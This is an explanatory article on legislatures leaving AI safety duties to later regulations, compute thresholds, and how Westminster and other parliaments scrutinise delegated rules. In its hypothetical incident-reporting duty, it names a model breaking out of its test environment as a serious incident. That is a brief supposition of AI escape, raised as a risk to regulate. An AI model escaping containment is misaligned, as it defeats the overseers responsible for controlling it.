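# Leaving AI safety requirements to later legislation and regulations

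## What does it mean to leave an AI safety rule to later law?

AI safety laws require the companies that build or run AI to guard against serious harm, for instance by testing a model before release or telling a regulator when something has gone wrong. Few of these laws contain all of their own rules. The legislature usually leaves some for a minister, regulator or standards body to write later, which is called *deferral*. The term also covers cases where a government has promised an AI law but not yet written one.

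Leaving rules to later law is common. Most of the UK's general public law is made by ministers and other bodies under powers from Parliament, according to *Delegated Legislation*, a guide from the Hansard Society, a British research body that studies Parliament. The guide treats the practice as a necessary part of modern government and a problem only when ministers use it inappropriately. Still, who sees the draft of a safety rule and who can change it may depend on whether a parliament writes the rule or officials write it eighteen months later, even if the wording is identical.

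### The legal vocabulary

*Primary legislation* is law that the legislature itself debates, amends and passes. It is called a bill until it passes and an Act afterwards. One example is the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, which requires certain internet services to protect their users from illegal content.

*Regulations*, also known as secondary legislation, are binding rules that a minister, a cabinet or a regulator makes under an Act. For example, a presidential decree under South Korea's AI Basic Act sets a compute threshold, which is based on the amount of computation that went into a system. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations.

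A *delegated power* is a clause that permits someone to make regulations. In the Korean case, the clause is in Article 32, which lists safety duties and applies them to systems above a threshold that Chambers' *A blueprint for AI governance* describes as "set by Presidential Decree". Whoever holds such a power must act within its limits. British courts can strike down regulations that go beyond the power or breach human rights obligations, but they cannot strike down an Act. In *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny*, Hansard Society researchers England and Fox (2026) count this legal risk as a practical drawback of deferral, because a lawsuit can hold up an entire policy if its core is in regulations.

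Some bills, called *framework bills* or, by their critics, skeleton bills, consist almost entirely of delegated powers. The Hansard Society's *Framework legislation and Henry VIII powers* (2025) defines them as bills that contain powers rather than policy. The UK's Haulage Permits and Trailer Registration Bill of 2018 was one, because ministers needed a permit system for lorries before they knew the outcome of the Brexit negotiations. A House of Lords committee called it "wholly skeletal, more of a mission statement than legislation".

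A *Henry VIII power* lets ministers change an Act by regulation. Section 248 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, for example, lets the Secretary of State amend almost any provision of the Online Safety Act to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit certain serious offences. England and Fox call this a classic example, and the UK government concedes the power's "Henry VIII nature" in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026). But in 2013 ministers used another such power to update references to abolished welfare benefits in 18 older Acts, which the Hansard Society regards as harmless. Whether such a power is worrying depends less on the label than on how much its wording lets ministers change.

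### Three forms of deferral

The simplest form of deferral is a government promise to legislate later. This can be a defensible choice. In March 2026 the UK government sought a power to restrict children's access to internet services while it was still consulting on the subject. England and Fox argued that ministers should finish the consultation and then bring a bill, and could even legally commit themselves to introducing it. Parliament would then have had actual rules to consider and could have rewritten them. But under a promise to legislate, no rule applies in the meantime, and none may ever apply if the government changes or loses interest.

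Alternatively, the legislature passes a statute now and leaves its key terms to regulations. Section 248 does this for one group of chatbots. As the government's memorandum explains, the Online Safety Act already covers chatbots that search the live internet or let users share content with one another, but not those that answer only from their underlying model. Ministers can now use regulations to bring these services in, exempt some of them and choose the duties they will face, but the services stay outside the Act until ministers do so. Section 249 requires the Secretary of State to report to Parliament on progress by 31 December 2026 unless draft regulations arrive first. Later ministers will also have the power, and may want to use it quite differently. Canada's Bill C-34, a proposed law on social media and chatbots, has a similar structure. The Canadian law professor Geist (2026) points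 out in *The Law to Be Named Later* that the bill would cover no social media service until cabinet sets a user threshold.

A statute can also fix the duty and leave only the technical content to codes of practice or standards, which spell out how to comply. The EU's AI Act relies on European standards bodies for some of this work. In South Korea, much of it is left to non-binding guidelines, which rank below the Act, the decree and a layer of ministry notices. The law firm Baker Botts, in *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, lists three methods that the draft guidelines offered for measuring how much computation a system has used: theoretical estimates, statistical estimates and hardware logs. Most technical content of this kind is routine, but it can determine who has to comply, because a developer close to the 10²⁶ threshold could be above it by one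 method and below it by another.

The three differ in what happens if the later rule never arrives. If a law was only promised, there is no law. A statute with blanks binds nobody, or nobody on the points left blank. A fixed duty still binds the company, though how much testing or reporting it requires remains open to dispute.

Real statutes mix these forms. Korea's Act and decree both took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, so the duty and the threshold are both in force. The notice on how to carry out the duty was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when BSA, the software industry association, asked the ministry to delay it until work on revising the Act was complete (*「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안*, 2026).

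### One duty in four places

It helps to compare the different places in law where a single requirement could be set. Suppose that any company training frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) must tell a regulator within seven days about a serious incident, such as a model breaking out of its test environment. This example is hypothetical and assumes a British-style parliament.

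| Where the duty sits | Who writes it | Who can change it | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Act | Usually the government drafts it; Parliament debates, amends and passes it | Parliament, by another Act; ministers too, if they hold a Henry VIII power | The regulator or a prosecutor applies the penalty in the Act |
| Regulations | A minister or regulator, within the delegated power | The same minister or regulator, by new regulations; Parliament can override them with an Act | The same penalties, if the Act attaches them; the company can also argue in court that the regulations exceed the power |
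| A code of practice | Usually the regulator, often with advice from industry | The regulator, after any consultation that the Act requires | Usually nothing for departing from the code alone; the regulator has to show that the company broke the duty behind it |
| The company's own policy | The company | The company, whenever it likes | No penalty, unless some other law covers the same failure |

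Legislatures and ministers already write reporting duties of this shape, and they are not consistent about where the deadline goes. Section 247 of the Crime and Policing Act obliges coroners to notify Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, of certain child deaths. The deadline of five working days is in the Act, and lengthening it would normally take another Act. (Even so, the duty did not take effect when the Act passed. It has to wait for a start date.)

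While the same bill was going through Parliament, the government proposed requiring people with convictions or cautions for child cruelty to register their details with the police. It left the "content, timing, method, periodicity and review" of the notifications to regulations, on the grounds that these were technical and administrative details. Yet it acknowledged in its memorandum that the matching scheme for sex offenders is in primary legislation. That scheme runs to 41 sections and four schedules, and includes a three-day deadline for the first notification. The government chose regulations for the new scheme partly because it wanted to consult the police first and keep the scheme in step with a coming overhaul of the old one. Those may be good reasons, but they don't show that a deadline is a detail. For an AI incident it plainly isn't one, because a regulator that hears within a week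 may still be able to get a dangerous model switched off, while one that hears after three months can probably do little more than report on what happened.

South Korea has spread its AI safety rules over several levels. Article 32 of the Act includes a duty to respond to safety incidents. The ministry's draft notice of September 2025, two levels below the Act, included a seven-day deadline for reporting serious incidents, and the draft guidelines described good practice for handling them. The ministry could therefore later extend the deadline to thirty days, for example, without going back to the National Assembly.

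Codes can be even further removed from the legislature. Under section 248, ministers may make regulations that let Ofcom write a code for AI services. Parliament would vote on the regulations before Ofcom wrote the code.

The nearest real case of a duty that exists only as company policy involves a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that left nine people dead in February 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, later acknowledged that it had not told the police about troubling messages from the suspect, as Cheng reported for Reuters in June. The messages concerned a threat from a user rather than a failure of the model, so the case is only similar to the illustration. But the decision whether to call the police lay with the company, and JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) describes it as uncertain whether existing law imposed any duty to do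 so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, and the company faces lawsuits. Bill C-34 would make companies report their criteria for alerting the police, but Parliament would not write those criteria.

### Who sees a draft and who can change it

People arguing about deferral tend to conflate two kinds of scrutiny. *Public scrutiny* means anyone can read and comment on a draft rule before it takes effect. *Parliamentary scrutiny* means elected members can question, amend or reject the rule.

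The ministry opened the draft Korean decree to public comment for 40 days, until 22 December 2025. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025) reports that civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry complained that it would damage competitiveness. The executive then settled the text without needing a vote in the National Assembly. Geist notes that Canada's C-34 would similarly have a new commission publish each of its draft regulations for comment, while cabinet would decide which services the law covers, with no direct role for Parliament.

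By contrast, Parliament had a say over the AI power in section 248, though a hurried one, and the public had very little. The power entered the Crime and Policing Bill at report stage in the House of Lords, after the bill had completed its main stages in the Commons. Peers could debate the clause and vote on it, and MPs had one short stage at the end to accept it or send it back. But it came too late for the Commons committee stage, where members go through a bill clause by clause and outsiders can submit evidence.

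A rule can also go through both public consultation and parliamentary scrutiny, but MPs may be unable to change the details that the public was consulted on. Anyone who answered the consultation on the UK's plan to restrict children's access to internet services could argue for a different age limit. An MP voting later on the finished regulations could not change the limit, because Parliament can amend regulations only in a very few exceptional cases. This is true whether the regulations need a vote of approval (the affirmative procedure) or stand unless a chamber objects (the negative procedure).

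Consultation is a weaker check on ministers than a parliamentary amendment, because they can ignore every response, whereas an amendment to a bill binds them once Parliament has passed it. Consultation is better at finding mistakes, particularly in a technical field where most of the people who understand a threshold or a test work outside Parliament. But a government can't answer a question about Parliament's role by pointing to its consultation.

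Which AI safety requirements does an elected legislature need to write itself, and which can it safely leave to someone else? When it leaves a requirement to someone else, who should see the draft, and who should be able to stop it? Do these safeguards still work when the government that writes the rule also has a majority in the chamber that is supposed to check it?

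## Why do governments leave AI safety rules for later, and are the reasons good?

Governments and their advisers give several reasons for leaving safety rules out of an AI Act. They say that the technology moves too fast, that regulators understand it better than legislators do, and that nobody yet knows how to test a model properly. They also say that the rules should match those of other countries, and that a short bill now is better than a complete one in three years. Most of these reasons contain some truth, but governments usually leave more for later than the reasons justify.

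### Two proposals from 2024

*Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) makes a detailed case for deferral. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wrote it with academics while the UK government was drafting a bill on frontier models. Contributors included staff of Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Scale AI, though they didn't necessarily agree with every point. The paper recommends that Parliament keep most technical details out of the Act and delegate them to "competent and sufficiently resourced authorities". These details include thresholds, requirements, access to models, evaluation metrics and reporting formats.

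"Requirements" looks out of place in that list. Reporting formats are details, and evaluation metrics may be too, but requirements are what the law makes companies do. The institute leaves open which binding requirements, if any, developers should face, and it warns against writing their voluntary commitments into primary legislation. An Act written this way could set up institutions but contain almost no duties.

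The institute's favourite example is the UK's Automated Vehicles Bill, now an Act, which it praises for combining a clear intention with flexible implementation. The Act leaves the detailed safety principles for self-driving cars to ministers, but requires those principles to aim for at least the safety of a careful and competent human driver. A frontier AI bill drafted the same way would need to set a similar minimum aim for the rules it leaves for later.

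*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about how specific a duty should be. A principle might require developers to reduce risks to an acceptable level, while a rule might require them to run a particular test by a particular protocol. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely monitor compliance, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. Specific rules would follow as good practice emerged.

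Schuett and colleagues argue that developers are best placed to invent safety measures because they employ many of the leading safety researchers, but that market pressure pushes them to spend too little on safety. Under a principle, the company has to work out how to be safe and the regulator judges whether it has succeeded. If the law prescribed the measures instead, companies would have little reason to look for better ones. Schuett and colleagues accept that a regime with more rules might be better if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. They also mention that US nuclear regulation developed in the opposite direction, starting with concrete rules from in-house experts and becoming more principle-based later.

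This argument for deferral is weaker than it looks. *From Principles to Rules* proposes a binding duty on developers from the first day, which a framework bill does not impose. Schuett and colleagues also warn against too much detail at every level, including voluntary standards, so moving a premature rule from an Act into regulations wouldn't address their concern. They also think some duties are ready to be written as specific rules, such as which categories of information developers must report about their models.

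### AI changes faster than statutes

AI models are indeed improving quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest measurements from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached as much as 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

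A statute can therefore be out of date by the time it passes, as the EU's AI Act nearly was. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 dealt mostly with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and legislators had to add duties for general-purpose models before they adopted the Act in June 2024. If they had finished two years earlier, the Act would have had no rules designed for the models that now cause the most concern.

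An AI Act passed in 2022 would have left out a whole class of companies that needed duties of their own. A delegated power to update technical details wouldn't have been enough to fix this. The Commission would have needed something close to a power to legislate. Granting that power may be tempting in the EU, where the AI Act took three years to negotiate, but it is less so in a parliament that can pass a short bill in a few weeks.

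The pace of AI progress is also a reason not to wait. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a hundredfold in two years. A government that spent those two years writing regulations would leave very different models unregulated at the end than at the start. Even an outdated duty would at least give the regulator something to enforce in the meantime.

Many duties don't go out of date. A seven-day deadline for reporting serious incidents makes as much sense for a model that can work alone for a month as for one that can work alone for an hour. Test protocols, lists of dangerous capabilities and, above all, numerical thresholds go out of date quickly.

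### How far a fixed compute threshold falls behind

A compute threshold is the clearest example of a number that goes out of date. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Suppose an Act sets its threshold at the size of the largest training run of the day. If growth continues at that rate, the largest run will be 5 times the threshold after one year, 25 times after two and 125 times after three.

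The estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year. Growth may also slow, because part of it came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI expects these to reach about nine months by around 2027, beyond which they stop making economic sense. Training time has been growing by about 1.4 times a year. If it stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute would grow by 5 ÷ 1.4, or roughly 3.6 times a year. (Developers could make up for this by using more chips.)

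| Yearly growth in frontier training compute | Largest run ÷ threshold after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times (central estimate) | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| 4 times (low end of the interval) | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 6 times (high end of the interval) | 6 | 36 | 216 |
| 3.6 times (training runs stop getting longer) | 3.6 | 13 | 46 |

If the threshold is meant to identify frontier models, it is about 46 times too low after three years, even in the slowest case. Real thresholds have already started to fall behind the frontier. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the South Korean threshold.

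A threshold that is too low covers too many models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 publicly available models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in April 2025. They forecast 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. The number above 10²⁶ operations would grow from 2 to 81 over the same period. Some of these models will never fall under EU or US law, for instance because their developers release them only in China, but a regulator that planned for a few giant companies could still end up supervising many smaller ones. That would also undermine the proposal of Schuett and colleagues, who assume that the companies covered are few and rich enough to cope with vague duties.

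The calculation so far suggests raising the threshold, but better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, cites research estimating that algorithmic improvements are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. On that estimate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²⁵ after a year and 6 × 10²⁴ after three. By then, a minister who wants to keep up with the frontier would have multiplied the threshold by 125, and one who wants to keep catching the same dangerous capability would have divided it by 16, so their thresholds under the same Act would differ by a factor of 2,000.

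The purpose of a compute threshold is a policy choice, which the legislature can state in one sentence. After that, updating the number is mostly technical work. The Institute for Law & AI article recommends that any compute threshold come with a mechanism for updating it, and treats the threshold as a filter for finding models to examine more closely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also advises regulators to keep the number current, but advises against using compute alone to decide which safety measures a model needs.

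Growth in compute therefore justifies only a narrow power to change the compute threshold. It doesn't require ministers to decide later whether developers must test their models, what they must report or what happens if they refuse. The UK's section 248 lets ministers choose the duties as well as the services, which goes far beyond what growth in compute could justify. Even a power over the threshold alone needs limits, because a minister who could raise it indefinitely could exempt every company.

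The legislature might not need to delegate the number. Kumar and Manning also looked at a threshold that adjusts automatically, covering every model whose training run is within a factor of ten of the largest to date. The median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. An Act could contain that formula and leave the regulator to publish the current figure. The regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, so developers would have to report it. The law would also stop covering older models as the largest runs grew, even if those models were still dangerous.

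### Regulators know more than legislators

Few members of parliament could tell whether a model's training run was unusually large, let alone whether its safety tests were any good. A regulator can hire people who can, and it can review evidence too sensitive for public debate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that much of the evidence may be this sensitive. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR could share its main conclusions, but legislators would have very little evidence to check them against.

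This is a good argument for having a regulator, but a weaker one for letting the regulator or a minister write the duties. Schuett and colleagues think regulators have limited expertise themselves and are much better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed rules. They suggest that developers might have to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, which the regulator would assess. A legislature can put that duty in an Act without knowing what a good safety case contains.

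Delegating to "competent and sufficiently resourced authorities" is sensible only once such authorities exist. Deferral was also unlikely to work well in the UK in 2024 because the regulators lacked expertise. The Tony Blair Institute's paper describes many of them as short of resources, powers and technical knowledge of AI. The government had given them £10 million to build their capabilities, compared with £400 million by the end of the decade for the AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests frontier models. Yet the same paper advises against making the AI Safety Institute a regulator, because companies might then stop trusting it.

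METR's access to Anthropic was voluntary, and a regulator can't rely on companies to offer access. It needs legal powers to demand documents, interview staff and examine models, and to punish companies that refuse. If an Act leaves these powers to later regulations, the regulator will have to write its first rules using whatever companies choose to tell it.

Some of the questions aren't technical, such as how much risk of a mass-casualty accident the public should accept in return for better medicines. An engineer's opinion on that deserves no more weight than a legislator's, and voters can remove a legislator whose decision they dislike.

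### Nobody knows yet how to test the models

In 2024, Schuett and colleagues wrote that AI evaluation was far from a rigorous science. The field has since gained plenty of data but has not become much more stable. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had published an update whose title also referred to the growing difficulty of measurement.

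Even good measurements can give conflicting results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. In a breakdown by type of task, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for running finished models. An Act that based a safety limit on one of these percentages could miss what the others showed. Worse, a company could pass an outdated test and then tell a court that it had done everything the law required.

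The science of testing AI models is immature, so a legislature has good reason not to put a particular test into an Act. But a minister writing regulations next year won't know which test works either. The legislature should instead impose a general duty, such as a duty to evaluate each model for serious risks by the best available methods, publish a summary and give outside examiners access. The methods can then change every few months without a change in the law.

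Reporting duties can come early for the same reason. OpenAI says it has only a partial picture of how much AI is speeding up AI development, yet it thinks the law should require AI labs to track and publish indicators of this. The Act can reconcile the positions of the Tony Blair Institute and Schuett and colleagues by listing the kinds of information that companies must report and leaving the regulator to design the form.

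Other protections hardly depend on tests. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, a response to a California working group on frontier models, Weil, Arnold and Bullock argue that the law should protect employees who disclose risks to public safety even if the company has broken no law or policy. They also consider liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes, well suited to uncertain conditions because nobody has to decide in advance which precautions are right. Their warning about *safe harbours*, which shield a company from being sued if it follows approved practices, is also relevant to deferral. A legislature that grants this protection before anyone knows which practices work risks shielding companies that follow ineffective ones, and if it leaves the practices to a later code, it grants the protection without knowing what companies will have to do to qualify.

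### The rules should match those of other countries

A developer that sells the same model in thirty countries would rather not run thirty sets of tests, and small countries have little power to require their own. The privacy lawyer David Fraser made this argument in *Canada mustn't rush into legislating AI*, a 2023 article in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine. He thought it far-fetched that a market as small as Canada's could lead, and preferred to let larger economies go first. The Tony Blair Institute similarly argued that most AI development happens outside the UK, so a measure that only delays a model's release there does little for safety. Regulations are easier to adjust than an Act when larger economies change their rules.

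Foreign rules can change. In September 2024 the institute advised the UK to align with the EU's code of practice and with President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order when he took office the following January, so a British Act that had copied it would have been aligned with rules that no longer existed. This is a fair argument for flexibility, but a government that waits for foreign rules to settle may wait indefinitely.

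Governments also have more rules elsewhere to align with now. In January 2026 METR published a guide for lab staff that summarised California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU code, all of which deal with frontier developers. A parliament can copy a reporting duty from one of these into an Act as easily as a minister can copy it into regulations. If the aim is to follow a foreign threshold as it changes, the Act only needs to include a power to update that number.

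### Are regulations faster?

UK ministers defended their proposed power over children's access to internet services as a way to act "within months, not years". England and Fox think this overstates how much faster regulations are than a bill. Regulations that need a vote of approval typically become law within weeks of ministers presenting a draft, but a short bill on a single subject can also pass within weeks, or days if necessary.

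Most of the time it takes to make a rule is spent deciding what it should be, consulting the people it affects, drafting it and responding to objections. This work takes about as long whether the result is a clause in a bill or a paragraph in regulations.

| Route | Policy work and consultation | Time in Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Short bill | Months or longer, before the bill | A few weeks, or days in an emergency |
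| Regulations under an existing power | Months or longer, before the regulations | A few weeks, if they need a vote of approval |
| Framework bill, then regulations | Months or longer, often after the Act | The bill's own passage, then a few weeks more |

A government with no AI statute yet is choosing between the first route and the third, which goes through Parliament twice. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act of 2022 would have taken the third route. According to National Magazine, the government expected that writing the regulations would take at least two years of consultation and study after the bill became law. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, pointed out that Canada could use those two years to consult, write a new bill and pass it. Korea's notice on its safety duties was still a draft after eleven months. The technical standards for the EU's AI Act are also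 late.

Parliament can do what England and Fox describe, but it doesn't often do so. Bills compete for limited debating time, so a minister with a finished policy may still have to wait. A bill that passes in two days also gets very little examination, which removes much of the reason for using a bill. Regulations are clearly better when the same detail needs changing repeatedly. It would make little sense to pass a new Act every year to change a compute threshold, but that is a reason to delegate only the threshold.

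### Passing something now

The remaining argument is political. Public attention to AI safety often rises after an accident or a scandal and then fades, and a government that spends three years perfecting a bill may lose its majority or its interest in the meantime. A framework bill gives opponents less to fight over and lets the government start building a regulator, which the Tony Blair Institute expects to take several years. In the Canadian debate, Ashley Casovan of the Responsible AI Institute accepted that the bill was far from perfect and wanted its key definition clarified before it passed, but didn't think its faults justified abandoning it.

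This argument has some merit, because a regulator that begins hiring in 2027 will be more use in 2029 than one that doesn't yet exist. But setting up a regulator takes only a few clauses, and a legislature can write those in full, along with the regulator's powers to demand information and a handful of duties for companies that nobody seriously disputes. Such a bill would be about as short as a framework bill, and companies would have duties to comply with when it took effect. Industry would probably resist it more than a bill without those duties. If legislators leave the duties out to avoid that resistance, companies will still object when a minister tries to write them later, and by then fewer people may be paying attention.

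Ministers also want to be seen to act before they have decided what to do, though they rarely say so. England and Fox write that the UK government is under considerable political pressure to show decisive action on children's online safety, and that this partly explains why it asked for a broad power. In its own toolkit on delegated powers, the government advises departments that a lack of time to develop the policy is unlikely to justify such a power. Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, criticised the Canadian government's agility, comparing it to that of a person falling off a cliff.

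The motive is understandable, and a framework bill isn't necessarily bad because of it. But the minister gets credit when the bill passes, even though it doesn't protect the public until somebody writes the regulations. After the headlines appear, most of the pressure that produced the bill is gone. The Tony Blair Institute asked the government to publish a clear timeline for any second bill. That would help, but a government can miss its own deadline. A date in the Act for a basic set of duties to take effect, whether or not the regulations are ready, would be harder to ignore.

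## How much scrutiny do regulations get compared with a bill?

A government bill at Westminster goes through five stages in each House, and members can amend it at several of them. Most regulations become law without any debate, and Parliament can almost never amend the ones it does debate. But regulations face some checks that bills don't, including full review by the courts and, in some countries, public comment on the draft.

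### A bill at Westminster

First reading only introduces the bill. At second reading, members debate its general principles and vote on whether it should continue. In the Commons, a public bill committee then usually goes through the text line by line and may question outside witnesses, as the Hansard Society's glossary explains. The whole House can amend the bill again at report stage, then debates and votes on it a final time at third reading. The other House goes through the same five stages, and the two then send the bill back and forth until they agree on the text.

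The Online Safety Act took 19 months to get through Parliament, from March 2022 to October 2023. Before that, a joint committee of MPs and peers had spent months taking evidence on a draft. Ministers can now amend the Act under section 248.

Members often use their power to amend bills. In the 2019–21 session, peers tabled 3,188 amendments to government bills and the House made 700 of them, according to House of Lords statistics. Ministers propose most of the successful amendments, but often because someone else has found a fault in the bill or threatened to defeat the government in a vote.

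Some clauses still get very little attention, as section 248 did in the Commons. England and Fox explain that when MPs run out of time to consider changes made by the Lords, amendments from backbenchers and opposition parties usually fall without a vote, while those moved by a minister can still go ahead.

### Regulations that stand unless a House objects

British regulations usually take the form of a *statutory instrument*, and about two-thirds of those that reach Parliament follow the negative procedure. Under this procedure, the minister signs the instrument into law before presenting it to Parliament, and it remains law unless either House votes to annul it within 40 days, not counting long breaks.

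By convention, ministers leave at least 21 days between presenting an instrument of this kind and bringing it into force. They mostly comply. England (2024), in *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24*, counted 17 breaches among 291 instruments over six months. Two instruments, both about the sale of the Telegraph newspaper, reached Parliament after coming into force.

An MP who objects to a negative instrument can table a motion to annul it, but the government controls the Commons timetable and doesn't have to schedule a debate on the motion. In 2016–17, ministers presented 537 negative instruments, according to the House of Commons' *Sessional Returns*. MPs debated five of them in committee and none in the chamber.

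That figure alone isn't very damning, because many of these instruments make small changes that nobody wants to discuss. The greater worry is that MPs often can't get a debate when they ask for one. Fowler (2023), in *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system*, found that MPs tabled motions against 28 negative instruments between December 2019 and March 2023, and only 11 got a debate. In early 2023, 52 MPs from five parties signed a motion against an order that blocked a Scottish bill on gender recognition. The Commons held an emergency debate on the decision but did not debate the order itself before the deadline.

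Even when the government finds time for a debate, the debate may come too late. Vangimalla and West (2022) report in *Living on a prayer (motion)* that five of the eight Commons debates on negative instruments in the 2019–21 session took place after the 40 days had passed. MPs can still vote to revoke an instrument at that point, but the legal effect of such a vote is untested.

### Regulations that need a vote

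Under the affirmative procedure, the minister normally presents a draft and can't sign it until both Houses approve, or the Commons alone if it concerns tax. This usually takes four to six weeks. In an emergency, some Acts let ministers sign first and seek approval afterwards, which is how they imposed the coronavirus lockdowns in England.

In the Commons, a committee of 16 to 18 MPs usually debates the draft for up to 90 minutes. The whips pick a new committee for each instrument or group of instruments, and its members usually aren't experts in the subject, according to the Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation*. The committee votes on a motion that it "has considered" the draft, not on whether to approve it. The draft can go ahead even if the committee votes against that motion, according to Procedure Browser's *Motion to consider the instrument approved (House of Commons)*.

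The full House then votes without further debate. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, shows that on 28 April 2026 the Deputy Speaker put five sets of regulations to MPs together. They included a tax exemption for the Commonwealth Games, changes to chemical safety law and rules on offshore wind.

These debates seldom reach the 90-minute cap. Vangimalla and West calculated that the median Commons debate on affirmative instruments in 2019–21 lasted 20 minutes, and 37 debates ended within ten. Debates on negative instruments had a median of 70 minutes, presumably because MPs had asked for them. A longer limit would therefore do little for an instrument that MPs don't particularly want to discuss and can't change.

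The Lords spend somewhat longer on affirmative instruments, with a median of 46 minutes. They also have a Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, which examines the policy behind each instrument and has no equivalent in the Commons. In its *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026), the committee drew special attention to three instruments, including draft regulations for a database of private landlords.

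Hansard's *Procedure and Privileges Committee* (2026) records an April proposal to limit Lords chamber debates on regulations to 60 minutes for a trial period, with extensions in exceptional cases. Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, worried that this could shut down debate on important issues. She recalled that peers had spent three or four hours on the order banning the group Palestine Action. The committee's chair replied that the aim was to give members more certainty about timing. The same package included an extra weekly session for debating regulations.

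Regulations under section 248 must go through the affirmative procedure. A decision about which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers, and what their makers must do, could therefore get about twenty minutes in the Commons. England and Fox also warned that ministers could use such regulations to create further law-making powers, and rules made under those powers might not need a vote.

### How often does Parliament reject regulations?

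Parliament rejected 16 statutory instruments between 1950 and June 2022, according to the Hansard Society. The Commons rejected 11 of them, the last in 1979, and the Lords rejected five. Hodder Education Magazines' *The dangers of delegated legislation* reports that Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, put the total at 17 out of 170,000 instruments, or one in 10,000, in a 2016 lecture.

The totals vary partly because some people count votes to delay an instrument as rejections. An older Hansard Society count lists seven rejections by the Lords, including two delays. The records are also imperfect. In Hansard (2002), a minister warned that officials had only recently begun collecting the figures systematically.

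The one-in-10,000 rate probably makes Parliament look more passive than it is, because the 170,000 instruments appear to include some that never come before it, such as temporary local flying restrictions. A fairer comparison counts only the instruments that ministers presented to the Commons. Government figures on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, add up to about 23,000 between the 1997 and 2015 elections, or nearly 1,300 a year. The Commons rejected none of these and the Lords at most four, so the rejection rate was still below one in 5,000.

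The Lords have more formal power over regulations than over bills. Under the Parliament Acts, the Commons can eventually pass most bills without the Lords' consent, but those Acts don't apply to regulations. A Lords veto is final unless the government tries again, but peers are reluctant to use such a drastic power. In October 2015 they withheld approval from tax credit cuts that the government expected would save £4.4 billion. Ministers responded with a review of how to give the Commons the final say.

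Peers have since repeatedly declined to block regulations. UK Parliament's *Motion to stop the instrument becoming law rejected (House of Lords)* lists nine failed attempts to block affirmative instruments between 2018 and 2025. Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2026) records a tenth, which failed by 295 votes to 62 in February 2026.

Peers can instead pass a *regret motion*, which criticises regulations without stopping them. They did so by 94 votes to 90 in November 2026, over new sanctions powers. The regulations were already in force and remained so, according to Jewish News' *A rare victory for Israel in the House of Lords* (2026).

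Parliament can influence regulations without rejecting them. Departments sometimes withdraw a faulty instrument and present a corrected one, which happened six times in the six months that England studied.

### Canada, Australia and the United States

Canadian departments normally publish draft regulations in Part I of the *Canada Gazette*, the government's official journal, along with an analysis of their likely costs and benefits. Anyone can comment, usually for at least 30 days. The department then revises the draft, and the final version appears in Part II. Cabinet policy, rather than statute, generally requires this *pre-publication*, and the government can exempt a regulation from it.

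Canada's Parliament gets involved mainly after a regulation is law. A joint committee of MPs and senators checks whether the regulation is lawful and properly made, but doesn't judge whether the policy is good. One of its criteria is whether the regulation does something Parliament should have enacted itself, which would be a natural objection to a regulation that created major AI duties. The committee can propose that the government revoke a regulation, though it rarely does. If it does, the law treats both Houses as having agreed unless a minister forces a debate within 15 sitting days.

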